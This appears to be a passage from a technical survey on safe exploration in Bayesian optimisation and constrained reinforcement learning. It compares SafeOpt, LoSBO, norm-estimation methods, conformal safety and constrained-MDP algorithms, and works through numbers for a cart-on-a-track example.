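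A function can fall outside its error bars without causing an unsafe trial, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on each of 100 functions, with 20 trials per run. They set h slightly below each function's average value, so part of the interval was unsafe, and gave the algorithm a correct L. The three versions that use B had δ = 0.01. The table scales performance from 0% at the safety limit to 100% at the function's maximum.

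| Error bars | Runs that never started | Runs with a violation, average | Runs with a violation, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant width 2 | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| B = 2.5 (a quarter of the true norm) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| B = 10 (the true norm) | 30.4% | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| B = 20 (twice the true norm) | 68.3% | 0% | 0% | 76.7% |

The theorem guarantees a violation rate of at most 1% for each function separately. With B = 2.5, the average rate across functions is below 1%, so a test on many functions that checked only the average would not reveal a problem. But an engineer whose machine resembled the worst function would face thirteen times the permitted risk.

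The rows with a value of B use Real-β-SafeOpt, the paper's corrected version of the algorithm, which differs only in using the proved, computable width instead of a constant. With a valid B it had no violations in a million runs, but nearly a third of those runs never got beyond the initial safe settings, even though the algorithm was given the exact norm.

These percentages do not apply to learned dynamics, where an error in f matters only if the cart passes through the affected states, but can also build up over 300 steps.

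### Limiting the slope instead

Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm, LoSBO, whose safety depends only on L and on a limit E on the size of the measurement noise. Suppose that a controller gain of 2 gives a measured clearance of 30 cm, that the measurement is off by at most 5 cm, and that the clearance changes by at most 50 cm per unit of gain. The true clearance at another gain g is then at least 25 − 50·|g − 2| cm, so every gain between 1.5 and 2.5 keeps the cart inside the lines. In general, after measuring y at x_t, LoSBO adds a setting x to its safe set if

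y − E − L·d(x_t, x) ≥ h,

where d is the distance between the two settings. The Gaussian process only helps to choose which safe setting to try next. The user can therefore refit the kernel or change β at any time without affecting safety. If L and E are correct, no trial is ever unsafe, and there is no δ.

LoSBO had no violations in the same test. Only 0.018% of its runs never started, and its final performance was 90.9%, better than Real-β-SafeOpt's with the true norm. However, the experimenters computed L from the true function, added 10%, and set E to twice the actual noise limit. The absence of violations confirms the proof but does not show that an engineer would have chosen L correctly.

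Engineers do at least deal with limits on slope. The ripple from the rail joints, which raised the norm above 1,200, changes the slope of f by only about 0.06. Fiedler and colleagues suggest deriving the limit, L, from physical knowledge or an accurate simulation. They rule out estimating it from experiments on the machine, because those experiments would already have to be safe. *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, a 2026 review, cites a use of the Lipschitz approach for steering cars but calls finding an upper limit on the slope "not trivial".

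LoSBO has other drawbacks. Gaussian gusts have no maximum size, so no bound E is certain to hold. Setting E to about 3.3 standard deviations would cover 20 trials with 99% probability, but that brings back a δ and a fixed number of trials. LoSBO also uses each measurement on its own, so it never averages out the noise. Finally, SafeOpt is proven to eventually find the best setting it can safely reach, but that proof does not apply to LoSBO. The LoSBO paper suggests that the algorithm could fail to explore in some pathological cases, though it reports none.

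### Estimating the norm from data

An agent could also try to learn B as it goes. The norm of the regression's own prediction μ_n is easy to compute, but it tends to approach the true norm from below, and an underestimate is unsafe. *PACSBO* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2024) corrects for this with random functions. It generates many functions that fit the observations and otherwise consist of random kernel bumps, averages their norms, and adds a margin because the number of functions is finite. In an example with a true norm of 1, the smallest estimate that its test accepts is 5.71 after 5 observations, 2.96 after 20 and 1.71 after 50.

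The new assumption is that the true norm is no larger than the average norm of infinitely many such random functions. The paper acknowledges that this can fail, especially if the true norm is large, data are few and the random bumps are too small. Its theorem covers the estimate of the norm but not the safety of the whole algorithm. No trial failed in the hardware test, which tuned the controller of a real Furuta pendulum (a pendulum balanced on a rotating arm).

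Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, prove safety for the whole algorithm. They draw 1,000 random functions, sort them by norm, discard the largest (just under 80) and use the largest remaining norm as the bound on the true function's norm. The proof assumes that the true function's norm comes from the same probability distribution as the norms of the random functions. With their settings, the proved probability that no trial is unsafe is 0.9 × 0.99, or about 89%, and this figure holds with 99% confidence.

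The estimate was too low for two of 200 test functions, well within the permitted 10%. But the test functions were generated in nearly the same way as the random ones, so the test gives little evidence about functions that arise in other ways. The algorithm also adjusted controllers in six simulated tasks, including a lunar lander and a four-legged robot, and on a real Furuta pendulum, all without violating the limit. SafeOpt violated the limit frequently with a small guess for B, and with a large guess it mostly explored little or stopped early.

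The paper acknowledges that its assumption amounts to a prior distribution over f, and that nobody can sample from the distribution that produced the real machine. One of its examples shows why this matters for safety. A system that follows x′ = a·x settles down if a = 0.9999 and runs away if a = 1.0001. Performance can therefore change abruptly just beyond the edge of the safe region, where the agent has no data. The algorithm reduces the problem by estimating separate norms for small regions around the settings it has tried, but the estimate for a region that crosses the edge still depends on the assumption. Work on better estimates continues, for example in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence* (2026).

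### Accepting a chosen rate of violations

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, drop every assumption about f and accept that some trials will be unsafe. The user chooses a violation rate α and a number of trials T. After each trial the algorithm updates a running score,

Δ_{t+1} = Δ_t + η·(err_t − α′),

where err_t is 1 if trial t was unsafe and 0 otherwise, η is a step size, and α′ is a target slightly below α. The error bars widen as Δ rises. Once Δ reaches 1 they become infinitely wide, and the algorithm returns to its safe seed until the score has fallen. Since Δ adds up the violations in excess of the target and cannot rise far above 1, the number of violations is limited too. With 50 trials, α = 0.3, η = 2 and a starting score of zero, α′ is about 0.276.

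If the algorithm can observe without noise whether each trial was safe, the fraction of unsafe trials is certain to be at most α. If the observations are noisy, the algorithm needs a known bound on the tail of the noise, and it counts a trial as unsafe unless the measurement satisfies the safety limit by a margin. The guarantee then holds with probability 1−δ.

In one simulation, both algorithms used a length scale three times too long. More than 30% of SafeOpt's trials were unsafe over a considerable part of the 50-trial run, while the conformal algorithm stayed below its target of 30% throughout. In a second test, the algorithms recommended 100 films to each of ten users, and a film counted as unsafe if the user had rated it below 4 out of 5. SafeOpt's target was zero unsafe recommendations, but with an assumed B of 3 it made some. The conformal algorithm again stayed within its target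 rates.

The method allows some violations, which is acceptable for film recommendations, but a robot may not survive its first one. On the cart, α = 0.1 would permit ten unsafe episodes in a hundred, with no limit on how bad they are. The method is also poorly suited to a budget for expected cost. A policy slightly over the budget of 25 might incur no cost in nearly nine episodes out of ten. To detect such a policy from single episodes, the algorithm would need a margin so large that even an episode with no cost counted as unsafe. The algorithm would instead have to average over many episodes of the same policy.

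### How well the norm bound can be defended

Because B is explicit, a reader of the theorem knows which functions it covers. Nobody can say exactly which functions a constant width of 2 covers, and the error bars of neural networks come with no such statement either. An explicit B helps mathematicians compare theorems, but it is much less useful to an engineer, who cannot check B against anything known about the machine and whose software may not use B at all.

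In the experiments, a conservative B preserved safety, but when B was twice the true norm, two thirds of the runs never started. In an example by Tokmak and colleagues, a guess of five times the true norm left SafeOpt with no setting it could try. Fiedler and colleagues add that without a sense of what norm is typical, nobody can tell whether a guess is conservative. Users are also likely to lower B until the cart moves, because a cart that doesn't move is an obvious failure, while a B that is too small goes unnoticed until something breaks. The narrower error bars of Teutsch and colleagues depend little on B near the data, so they would weaken these objections to a conservative B if their proof covered data that the agent chose itself.

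The strongest reply is that some prior assumption is unavoidable. Tokmak and colleagues argue that there would be no practical bounds without some limit on the complexity of f, and the proposed repairs all rely on assumptions too. LoSBO needs L and E, the norm estimates need a distribution over functions, and even the conformal method needs a safe seed and allows some violations. But this does not justify assuming B in particular. Fiedler and colleagues accept assumptions but want ones that the user can judge, and a limit on slope is easier to judge than a limit on a norm.

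For learned dynamics, switching to a slope limit would often add few assumptions, since many of the theorems already require Lipschitz constants. But the error bars would widen in proportion to the distance from the nearest observation. That may be tolerable for the cart, whose model has three inputs. A robot with dozens of joints and sensors is nearly always far from any state it has visited before, so its error bars could be too wide to allow much exploration.

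## From model error to an upper bound on a policy's cost

Suppose the constants are right and the error bars contain the true dynamics. Each error bar limits how far the cart's next state can be from the prediction at a single time step, but the cost budget covers a whole episode of 300 steps. A safety proof therefore has to use these one-step limits to bound the policy's cost over the whole episode.

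### The worst plausible model

The connection starts with the inequality behind the agent's rule for accepting policies. On the calibration event the true dynamics f are one of the plausible models, so the pessimistic cost is at least the true cost:

(highest J_c(π, f̃) over all plausible f̃) ≥ J_c(π, f).

As and colleagues prove this result in two lines, and their entire safety claim depends on it. It holds simultaneously for every policy and every episode, so an agent can compare any number of policies without increasing the failure probability δ.

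A policy's true cost can be within budget even when its upper bound is not. Suppose the agent knows only that the cart's load is light, medium or heavy, and a policy that brakes late has an expected cost of 2, 8 or 31 in the three cases. With a budget of 25, the agent must reject this policy because its upper bound is 31, even if the load is medium and the true cost is 8. It can accept a policy that brakes earlier, with costs of 1, 4 and 20, because every cost is within budget.

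The agent can check three models one by one, but the real plausible set contains every function that fits inside the error bars. Dividing the track into 100 positions, the speed into 20 values and the push into 10 gives 20,000 cells. Each cell has one error bar for position and one for speed, so even if the truth could lie only at the top or bottom of each bar, there would be 2^40,000 plausible models.

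On a grid this small, the agent can find the worst model without trying every one, by working backwards from the end of the episode and picking the worst outcome in each cell separately. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state components. Vignola and colleagues tested their algorithm on a remote-controlled race car with 45 numbers in each observation, and ten values for each number would give 10^45 cells. Wendl and colleagues call the search for the worst model intractable.

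The agent needs a number that is certain to be at least as high as the policy's maximum cost over all plausible models. If it tries only a thousand of them and takes the highest cost it finds, the result can be lower than the true cost, and the agent may accept a dangerous policy. The proofs instead derive an upper bound by limiting how much a policy's cost can differ between two models.

### Changing the model one step at a time

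For any plausible model f̃, let V_t(s) be the expected cost from step t to the end of the episode if the cart is in state s at step t and moves according to f̃. If the cart follows the true dynamics f for the first t steps and f̃ afterwards, the expected cost of the whole episode is J_c(π, f̃) when t = 0 and J_c(π, f) when t = T, the length of the episode.

Raising t by one changes a single transition. From the state s_t, the cart lands at f(s_t, a_t) + w_t instead of f̃(s_t, a_t) + w_t, and it follows f̃ from there in both cases. Adding up all T changes gives an exact identity:

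J_c(π, f̃) − J_c(π, f) = E_f [ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} ( V_{t+1}(f̃(s_t, a_t) + w_t) − V_{t+1}(f(s_t, a_t) + w_t) ) ].

E_f is the average over episodes of the real system. The remaining task is to bound how much one displaced landing point can change the expected future cost.

### How noise limits the damage of a small error

Without noise, a one-millimetre change in where the cart comes to rest can raise its remaining cost from 0 to nearly 300. This can happen when the change moves the cart from half a millimetre inside the line to half a millimetre outside, and the cart stays there.

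Gusts remove this jump. They spread each predicted landing point into a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 cm. Two such curves with centres 1 mm apart have 99.2% of their probability in common, so whatever happens afterwards, the expected remaining cost can differ only through the other 0.8%.

As and colleagues use a general form of this argument, from a lemma by Sham Kakade and co-workers. If V lies between 0 and V_max, and w is Gaussian with standard deviation σ_w in every component, then for any two landing points m̃ and m

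|E V(m̃ + w) − E V(m + w)| ≤ V_max · min{ ‖m̃ − m‖/σ_w, 1 }.

The noise level σ_w is in the denominator because the overlap depends on the displacement relative to the width of the curves. A displacement of 1 mm is small next to gusts of 5 cm but not next to gusts of 1 mm. The lemma does not require V to be continuous, so it applies to the cart's cost, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the line.

The remaining cost is at most T·C_max, where C_max is the largest cost of a single step. With this as V_max, As and colleagues obtain

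|J_c(π, f̃) − J_c(π, f)| ≤ T·C_max · E_f [ Σ_{t=0}^{T−1} (1 + √d_s)·β_n·‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖/σ_w ].

Here d_s is the number of state components, and ‖σ_n‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared uncertainties. The product (1 + √d_s)·β_n·‖σ_n‖ is an upper bound on the distance between the two models' predictions. The final statement omits the cap at 1 used in the proof, which makes the bound simpler but looser.

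On the cart, a position error of 1 mm at a single step changes the expected cost by at most 300 × 0.02 = 6. If the same error can occur at every step, the bound rises to 1,800, six times the maximum cost of an episode.

### A penalty in place of the search

The average in this bound is taken over episodes of the real system, which the agent cannot simulate. But the same argument works if the cart follows the mean model μ_n instead of the true dynamics before switching to f̃, and the agent can then simulate the whole path.

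Wendl and colleagues use this form for their discounted problem. The largest remaining cost is now C_max/(1−γ), and an extra factor γ appears because an error affects costs only from the next step on. For every plausible f̃,

J_c(π, f̃) ≤ E_{μ_n} [ Σ_{t=0}^{∞} γ^t ( c(s_t, a_t) + λ·‖σ_n(s_t, a_t)‖ ) ],

and a sufficient value for the uncertainty penalty λ is

λ = C̄ · γ/(1−γ) · (1 + √d_s) · β_N/σ_w.

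C̄ is the larger of C_max and an upper bound on k(x, x). β_N is the width for the last of N episodes, so a longer training run requires a larger λ.

The agent now simulates a single model and adds a penalty to the cost wherever that model is uncertain, instead of searching for the worst model. The right-hand side is an ordinary expected total cost, so standard reinforcement learning methods can estimate it. The inequality holds for any policy, but Wendl and colleagues apply it to SOOPER's prior policy, a cautious policy known to be safe before learning starts, to decide when the agent must switch to it during an episode.

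### How large the penalty is

To see the size of λ, take γ = 0.99, C̄ = C_max = 1, d_s = 4, β_N = 3 and σ_w = 0.1. These are round numbers for illustration, not values from an experiment. Then

λ = 1 × 99 × 3 × 3/0.1 = 8,910.

Suppose the model is very good, with an uncertainty ‖σ_n‖ of 0.001 at every step, a hundredth of the noise level. The penalty is then 8.91 per step, and its discounted sum over all steps is 891. The true cost can never exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, so the bound gives no information about the policy. Even the choice of β_N = 3 favors the bound, since the cart example required a width of 5.26 after a single observation, even with B = 2.

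When the uncertainty is the same at every step, the total penalty is λ·‖σ_n‖ times the highest possible cost, so the bound is useless unless ‖σ_n‖ is below 1/λ, or about 0.00011. The penalty falls to 10 when the uncertainty is about 0.000011.

This is far more accuracy than an agent could realistically achieve. After n observations at one state and action, the uncertainty of each state component is about σ_w/√n. Reaching 0.000011 with four components takes about 320 million observations at, or very near, every state and action the policy visits.

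An agent with this λ would be safe, but it could not certify any new policy within a realistic amount of training. Implementers therefore tune λ instead, and the proof then no longer guarantees the inequality.

### Which factors make the bound loose

The dimension factor 1 + √d_s, which triples λ in the example, is unnecessary. Each component of a plausible model is within β_n·σ_{n,j} of the mean model, so summing the squares gives ‖f̃ − μ_n‖ ≤ β_n·‖σ_n‖. Vignola and colleagues use this to prove the bound with λ = C_max·T·β_n/σ_w for episodes of length T. They also show that the uncertainty can be summed along either model's path, so the bound can use the smaller total. The bound still depends on the dimension through ‖σ_n‖, which is ten times the uncertainty of one component when a hundred components are equally uncertain.

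The Gaussian lemma is also loose. For small displacements, the total variation distance between the two Gaussians is about 0.4·‖m̃ − m‖/σ_w, but the lemma uses a constant of 1 instead of 0.4.

The horizon loosens the bound the most because an error can occur at every step and each error can affect the cost of all remaining steps. The bound therefore grows with T², or with 1/(1−γ)² in the discounted problem. In the example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 multiplies the total penalty by about a hundred, while the highest possible cost rises only tenfold.

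Lobel and Parr (2024) examine this growth in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*. The simulation lemma is a classic bound on the error in a policy's value when the model's transition probabilities are slightly wrong. Suppose that, from any state, the model misplaces a share p of the probability of the next state. If the cost function is known and lies between 0 and 1, the lemma bounds the error by γp/(1−γ)². Lobel and Parr point out that its proof implicitly lets the model misplace another share p at every step, so the total misplaced probability eventually exceeds 1.

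They track the overlap instead. After one step, the true system and the model still have a share of at least 1 − p in common, and after t steps at least (1 − p)^t. This gives the bound

1/(1−γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − p)),

which never exceeds the highest possible cost. They state the result for finitely many states, but the overlap argument also works for the Gaussian example if integrals replace the sums. There, an uncertainty of 0.001 allows a prediction error of 0.003, which gives p ≈ 0.012.

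The table applies the improvements one after another to the same example, in which the highest possible cost is 100.

| Analysis | Extra cost if the uncertainty is 0.001 | Uncertainty for an extra cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| λ from Wendl and colleagues | 891 | 0.000011 |
| Without 1 + √d_s, as in Vignola and colleagues | 297 | 0.000034 |
| Also with the exact overlap of the bell curves | 118 | 0.000084 |
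| Also with the compounding of Lobel and Parr | 54 | 0.000094 |

The last step makes a big difference when the model is poor and very little when it is good. Lobel and Parr attribute this to the classic bound being the best possible linear approximation to theirs for small errors. With all the improvements, the example still needs about 4.5 million observations per place, down from 320 million. The last row also has the drawback of requiring a limit on the error that holds everywhere, while the penalty counts only the uncertainty along the policy's path.

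### When the worst case is real

Lobel and Parr use a two-state system to show that no formula using only p and γ can give a tighter bound. On the track, their example corresponds to a cart that never leaves the safe zone in reality, but in the model crosses the line with probability 1.2% at each step and never comes back. The true cost is 0, and the cost under the model is 54.

Most carts can return to the safe zone, however. If the policy always brings the cart back within a few steps, a displaced landing point adds at most a few units of cost, rather than a hundred. The proofs by As and colleagues and by Vignola and colleagues reflect this in an intermediate step, which uses the root mean square of the expected remaining cost after the displaced step. Both then replace that quantity with its largest possible value, T·C_max. If the expected remaining cost were at most 5 from every state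 and under every plausible model, a twentieth of λ would be enough in the example. But the agent would first have to prove that limit for every plausible model, which again requires a search for the worst case.

### Precise machines and other kinds of noise

A tenfold reduction in the noise σ_w raises λ tenfold. The penalty stays the same at places the agent has visited often, because less noise makes the observations more accurate. σ_n then falls in proportion to σ_w, and the bound depends on them only through their ratio. At places the agent has hardly visited, σ_n reflects missing data rather than noise, so the penalty rises tenfold, and in a noiseless system no finite λ is large enough.

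The lemma also needs noise in every state component. A gust on a real cart mainly changes its speed, and the position follows from the speed with hardly any randomness of its own. The bound depends on the size of the error in the predicted position relative to this much smaller noise, so it can become enormous even when the gusts are strong.

Vignola and colleagues note that the Gaussian assumption can be relaxed to sub-Gaussian noise if the costs, rewards, dynamics and policies all have limited slopes, but this introduces a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If each step can increase an earlier error by 1%, an error in the first step can be about 20 times as large after 300 steps. At 10% per step, the factor is about 2.6 trillion. The cart's cost would not meet the slope condition anyway, because its slope at the line is infinite.

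### Checking a finite number of models

Vignola and colleagues consider the earlier ways of tightening the constraint too conservative. Their algorithm replaces the search with a finite sample of M models, drawn at random from the Gaussian process before learning starts. If M is large enough, with probability at least 1−δ some sample is within a small distance ζ of the true dynamics in every component at every state and action. After each episode, the algorithm clips all the samples to the current error bars. On the calibration event, clipping never moves a sample further from the true dynamics.

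The agent then accepts a policy only if its cost is at most d − Δ_ζ under every sampled model, where

Δ_ζ = ζ·√d_s·T²·C_max/σ_w.

The cost-difference argument shows that the true cost exceeds the cost under the close sample by at most Δ_ζ, so the true cost is at most d, even if we don't know which sample is the close one.

This avoids adding a penalty at every uncertain state, because the agent computes what each sampled model would do to the cart. But the factor T² remains, and it now determines how close the nearest sample must be to the true model. Suppose the cart's budget is 25 and the agent can give up 5 of it. With T = 300, two state components and gusts of 5 cm, ζ must be about 2 micrometres.

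Random functions rarely come that close. Vignola and colleagues prove that the following number of samples is enough:

M ≥ ln δ / ln( 1 − exp( −d_s·(B²/2 + φ(ζ)) ) ),

where exp(−φ(ζ)) is the probability that one component of a random function, measured from the prior mean, stays within ζ of zero everywhere. In the units of the earlier example, with a prior variance of 1 and lengths in units of 50 cm, the probability of being within 2 micrometres of zero at just one point is about 3 in a million. With B = 2 and δ = 0.05, that alone pushes M above ten trillion, and the requirement to be close everywhere pushes it higher still. Vignola and colleagues describe their formula as a conservative worst case and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice. With fewer samples, however, their theorem no longer guarantees that any of the models is close to the truth.

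## The whole argument in a finite state space

Much of this trouble disappears when the system has finitely many states and actions. The agent can estimate each transition probability by counting and calculate the width of the error bars from the counts, without a kernel or a norm bound. *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) proves every step of the safety argument in this setting for an algorithm called OptPess-LP.

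### Error bars from counting

Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions, T the length of an episode and K the number of episodes. The agent counts N(s, a), the number of times it has taken action a in state s, and estimates the probability of moving to s′ as

P̂(s′ | s, a) = (visits to (s, a) that led to s′) / N(s, a).

OptPess-LP keeps a separate count for each time step, because it allows the probabilities to change during an episode. The formulas here leave that out. With probability at least 1−δ, every estimate in every episode is within

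β(s, a) = √( Z/N(s, a) ), where Z = ln(16·S²·A·T·K/δ),

of the truth. For a single estimate this follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value. The proof then adds up the failure probabilities over all states, actions, next states, time steps and possible numbers of visits. That is a huge number of cases, but it enters only through a logarithm. For the cart on a grid of 100 positions and 20 speeds, with 10 pushes, 300 steps, a million episodes and δ = 0.05, Z is about 43.

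The agent chooses its own data here too, so the proof gives every state-action pair an imaginary stack of K cards, each showing a next state drawn before learning starts. Each visit turns over the next card. The agent's strategy determines how many cards it turns over but not what is on them. If the error bars hold for every possible number of cards, they also hold for the number the agent turns over.

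The proof treats each pair separately, so it doesn't use smoothness. A thousand visits to one cell of the grid therefore determine its transition probabilities to within about 0.21 but provide no information about the cell next to it.

### How OptPess-LP chooses a policy

Before each episode the agent raises its estimate ĉ of the cost by a bonus:

c̲(s, a) = ĉ(s, a) + (1 + T·S)·β(s, a).

The 1 covers the error in ĉ, which is also an average of observations. The term T·S covers the error in the transitions. Each of the S next-state probabilities can be wrong by up to β, and landing in the wrong state changes the remaining cost by at most T, since no step costs more than 1. Changing the model one step at a time, as for continuous states, then proves that a policy's expected total of c̲ in the estimated model is at least its true expected cost. The bonus plays the same role as the uncertainty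 penalty λ·σ_n, but doesn't require the noise to be Gaussian.

The agent also raises the estimated reward by a multiple of β. Actions it knows little about therefore look both profitable and dangerous.

At first the cost bonus is so large that no policy appears to meet the budget d. The agent must therefore start with a baseline policy whose expected cost c_b is known and below d. (A known upper bound on c_b is enough if it is below d.) The agent runs the baseline until the baseline's pessimistic cost falls below (d + c_b)/2, halfway between its true cost and the budget.

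From then on, the agent picks the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose pessimistic cost is at most d. This is a linear program whose unknowns are the probabilities q_t(s, a) of being in state s and taking action a at step t. The expected reward and cost are both weighted sums of these probabilities. Standard software can solve the program exactly, though the cart's grid would need six million unknowns. The resulting policy usually chooses some of its actions at random.

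The safety proof is now complete. The baseline is safe by assumption. Every later policy has a pessimistic cost of at most d, so on the calibration event its true cost is also at most d.

### Two states and two pushes

Suppose the cart has only two states, inside and outside the lines. Each episode starts with the cart inside. The agent pushes it once, gently or hard, and the episode has a cost of 1 if the cart ends up outside. A gentle push sends it outside 5% of the time. A hard push does so 10% of the time but earns more reward. The budget is 0.2, and the gentle push is the baseline.

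If the agent knows the costs, the only error that matters is in its estimate of the probability of ending up outside, so β alone is enough as the bonus. With K = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, Z is about 20. The pessimistic cost of a push is then its observed frequency of ending outside plus √(20/N).

The baseline phase ends when 0.05 + √(20/N) drops below 0.125, which takes about 3,600 gentle pushes. The hard push still has a pessimistic cost of 4.47, far more than any episode can cost, because the algorithm does not cap its bonuses. But the agent may use it with a small probability p, as long as

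(1 − p)·0.125 + p·4.47 ≤ 0.2,

which allows p = 1.7%. Each hard push shrinks the bonus and raises the permitted probability. The table assumes that observed frequencies match the true ones and that the agent pushes hard as often as it may.

| Hard pushes so far | Bonus | Pessimistic cost | Permitted probability | Episodes so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.47 | 4.47 | 1.7% | 3,600 |
| 10 | 1.41 | 1.51 | 6% | 3,900 |
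| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 19% | 4,600 |
| 500 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 47% | 5,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.24 | 69% | 6,700 |
| 2,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 100% | 7,900 |

The hard push was always within budget, but the agent needed 7,900 episodes to establish this. The general bonus in OptPess-LP would be five times as large here and would apply at both steps, so the baseline phase alone would last more than 400,000 episodes.

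Randomising in this way is safe only on average, and an agent that knows c_b can do it without a model. Suppose the full-size cart has a budget of 25 and a baseline that costs 20, which leaves 5 for exploration. The agent could drive straight off the track in 1.8% of episodes, chosen at random, and its expected cost would still be at most 0.982 × 20 + 0.018 × 300, or about 25.

### Why a small margin slows learning

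Write Δ = d − c_b for this unused budget, the baseline's safety margin. Theorists measure the speed of learning by regret, the reward the agent loses compared with the best safe policy, summed over all episodes. Liu and colleagues prove that, up to constants and logarithms, the regret of OptPess-LP is at most

(T³/Δ)·√(S³·A·K),

plus a term for the baseline phase that does not grow with K. The average loss per episode therefore falls towards zero, like 1/√K.

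The agent must first learn the baseline's cost to an accuracy comparable to the margin Δ, and halving the error takes four times as many visits. If the gentle push had sent the cart outside 17% of the time, leaving a margin of 0.03 instead of 0.15, the baseline phase would have lasted about 89,000 episodes.

The second effect comes later. The best safe policy often fails the pessimistic test, so the agent can use it only in a mixture with the baseline, and a small margin allows only a small share of the best policy in that mixture. The reward bonus includes a factor T/Δ so that the agent will explore such mixtures, but this factor also makes it spend more episodes on actions that turn out to be poor.

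Part of this slowness is unavoidable. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves a lower bound on regret with one term proportional to √K/Δ_max and another to 1/(Δ·Δ_max), where Δ_max is the largest margin of any policy.

The first term arises when the most rewarding action has a cost either equal to the budget or slightly above it, by some ε. If ε is about 1/√K, K episodes are too few to tell which. A safe agent must allow for the higher cost by giving a share of about ε/Δ_max to a lower-cost action, and if the cost in fact equals the budget, it wastes that share in every episode. The second term comes from trying an unknown action. If its cost may be above or below the budget by about Δ_max, finding out which takes roughly 1/Δ_max² tries. Until then, the baseline's margin allows the action in only a fraction Δ/Δ_max of episodes, so the tries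 take about 1/(Δ·Δ_max) episodes.

*Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) had listed as an open question whether a safe algorithm could avoid dividing √K by the margin. The lower bound rules this out for Δ_max. It leaves open how much regret a baseline with a much smaller margin than Δ_max must add in the long run.

### Tighter bonuses

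*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) keeps the pessimistic cost but lets the agent choose the model as well as the policy. To encourage exploration, its linear program searches the plausible model set for the combination of model and policy with the highest raised reward. Its error bars also depend on the variance of each transition, so they are narrower for outcomes that are nearly certain or nearly impossible. *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tightens the bonus again in an algorithm called DOPE+, which replaces the worst-case remaining cost, T, with a bound on how much that cost varies along an episode. Yu, Lee and colleagues also found a gap in the DOPE proof, because DOPE's bonus can grow as data arrive, and closed it with a slightly larger bonus that cannot grow.

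The last column of the table shows the values of the baseline-phase formulas for the cart's grid with Δ = 5. All entries omit constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Regret | Baseline phase | Episodes for the cart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | T³·√(S³AK)/Δ | T⁴S³A/min(Δ, Δ²) | 1.3 × 10²⁰ |
| DOPE | T³·S·√(AK)/Δ | T⁴S²A/Δ² | 1.3 × 10¹⁶ |
| DOPE+ | T^2.5·S·√(AK)/Δ | T³S²A/Δ² | 4.3 × 10¹³ |

At one episode per second, the DOPE+ figure is still about 1.4 million years. These figures are upper bounds, and an algorithm may do better than its bound. But when Δ is a fixed fraction of T, the regret bound for DOPE+ can be improved by a factor of at most about √S, because it is already within that factor of T^1.5·√(SAK), a lower bound that holds even for agents with no safety constraint.

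Bura and colleagues ran their experiments on two tiny systems, a loop of three states and a media player with a buffer of up to 20 packets. The media player could use a fast connection in half of its ten steps on average. Over 20 runs, neither OptPess-LP nor DOPE exceeded the budget. On the media player, OptPess-LP stayed with its baseline for so long that its regret was still growing linearly when DOPE's had begun to level off.

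Yu and colleagues report lower regret for DOPE+ than for DOPE over 200,000 episodes of a three-state problem, again without violations. But the bonus in their theorem would exceed 1,000 per step throughout that experiment, while the total cost of a 30-step episode is at most 30. With that bonus the linear program would never have had a solution, so they must have used smaller constants in the experiment than in the proof.

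Counting becomes impractical when there are many states. Kitamura and colleagues replace the table of counts with a linear model built on known features. They obtain safety in every episode and a regret bound that does not depend on the number of states. Their agent returns to the baseline whenever its error bars for the baseline are too wide, and the number of such episodes grows only logarithmically in K.

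### Limiting the total violation instead

An agent without a baseline can still be required to violate the constraint less over time. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, study algorithms that are optimistic about cost as well as reward. The agent may run any policy that would meet the budget under some plausible model. Such a policy always exists because the true model is plausible, but the one the agent runs may be unsafe. For two of the algorithms, they prove that the total excess over the budget, counting only the episodes that exceed it, grows no faster than √K. The average excess per episode therefore tends to zero, although the total may keep growing.

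Efroni and colleagues could bound only the signed sum of excess costs for two other algorithms, which adjust a Lagrange multiplier on cost instead of solving a constrained program. In that sum, low-cost episodes offset high-cost ones. A cart that alternates between policies with costs of 0 and 50 has a signed excess of zero against a budget of 25, yet it is unsafe in half of its episodes. *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization* (2024) analyzes a method of this kind under the stricter measure, which does not allow this offsetting, and gives regret of order √K/Δ_max.

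Liu and colleagues also offer a second algorithm, a compromise for an agent that knows that some policy achieves a cost c_b but not which policy does. It tightens the budget at first and relaxes it gradually, so that later episodes under the budget make up for early violations. The signed excess then stays below a fixed limit however long training lasts. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) separates two goals for the final policy, one allowing a small violation and the other none. Neither goal guarantees safety in the training episodes before the agent returns that policy.

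### Known transitions, unknown safety

A planetary rover, by contrast, knows where each move will take it but not which places are too steep. Counting cannot help, because the first visit to an unsafe state is already a violation. The rover has to judge whether a place is safe from what it knows about neighbouring places, which again requires smoothness.

The agent must also be able to leave the states it enters. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), Teodor Moldovan and Pieter Abbeel defined exploration as safe if the agent can still return to where it started with at least a chosen probability. They allowed uncertain transitions and proved that finding the best exploration policy among those guaranteed to be safe is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. Their practical algorithm searches a smaller set of safe policies, so it can miss the best one.

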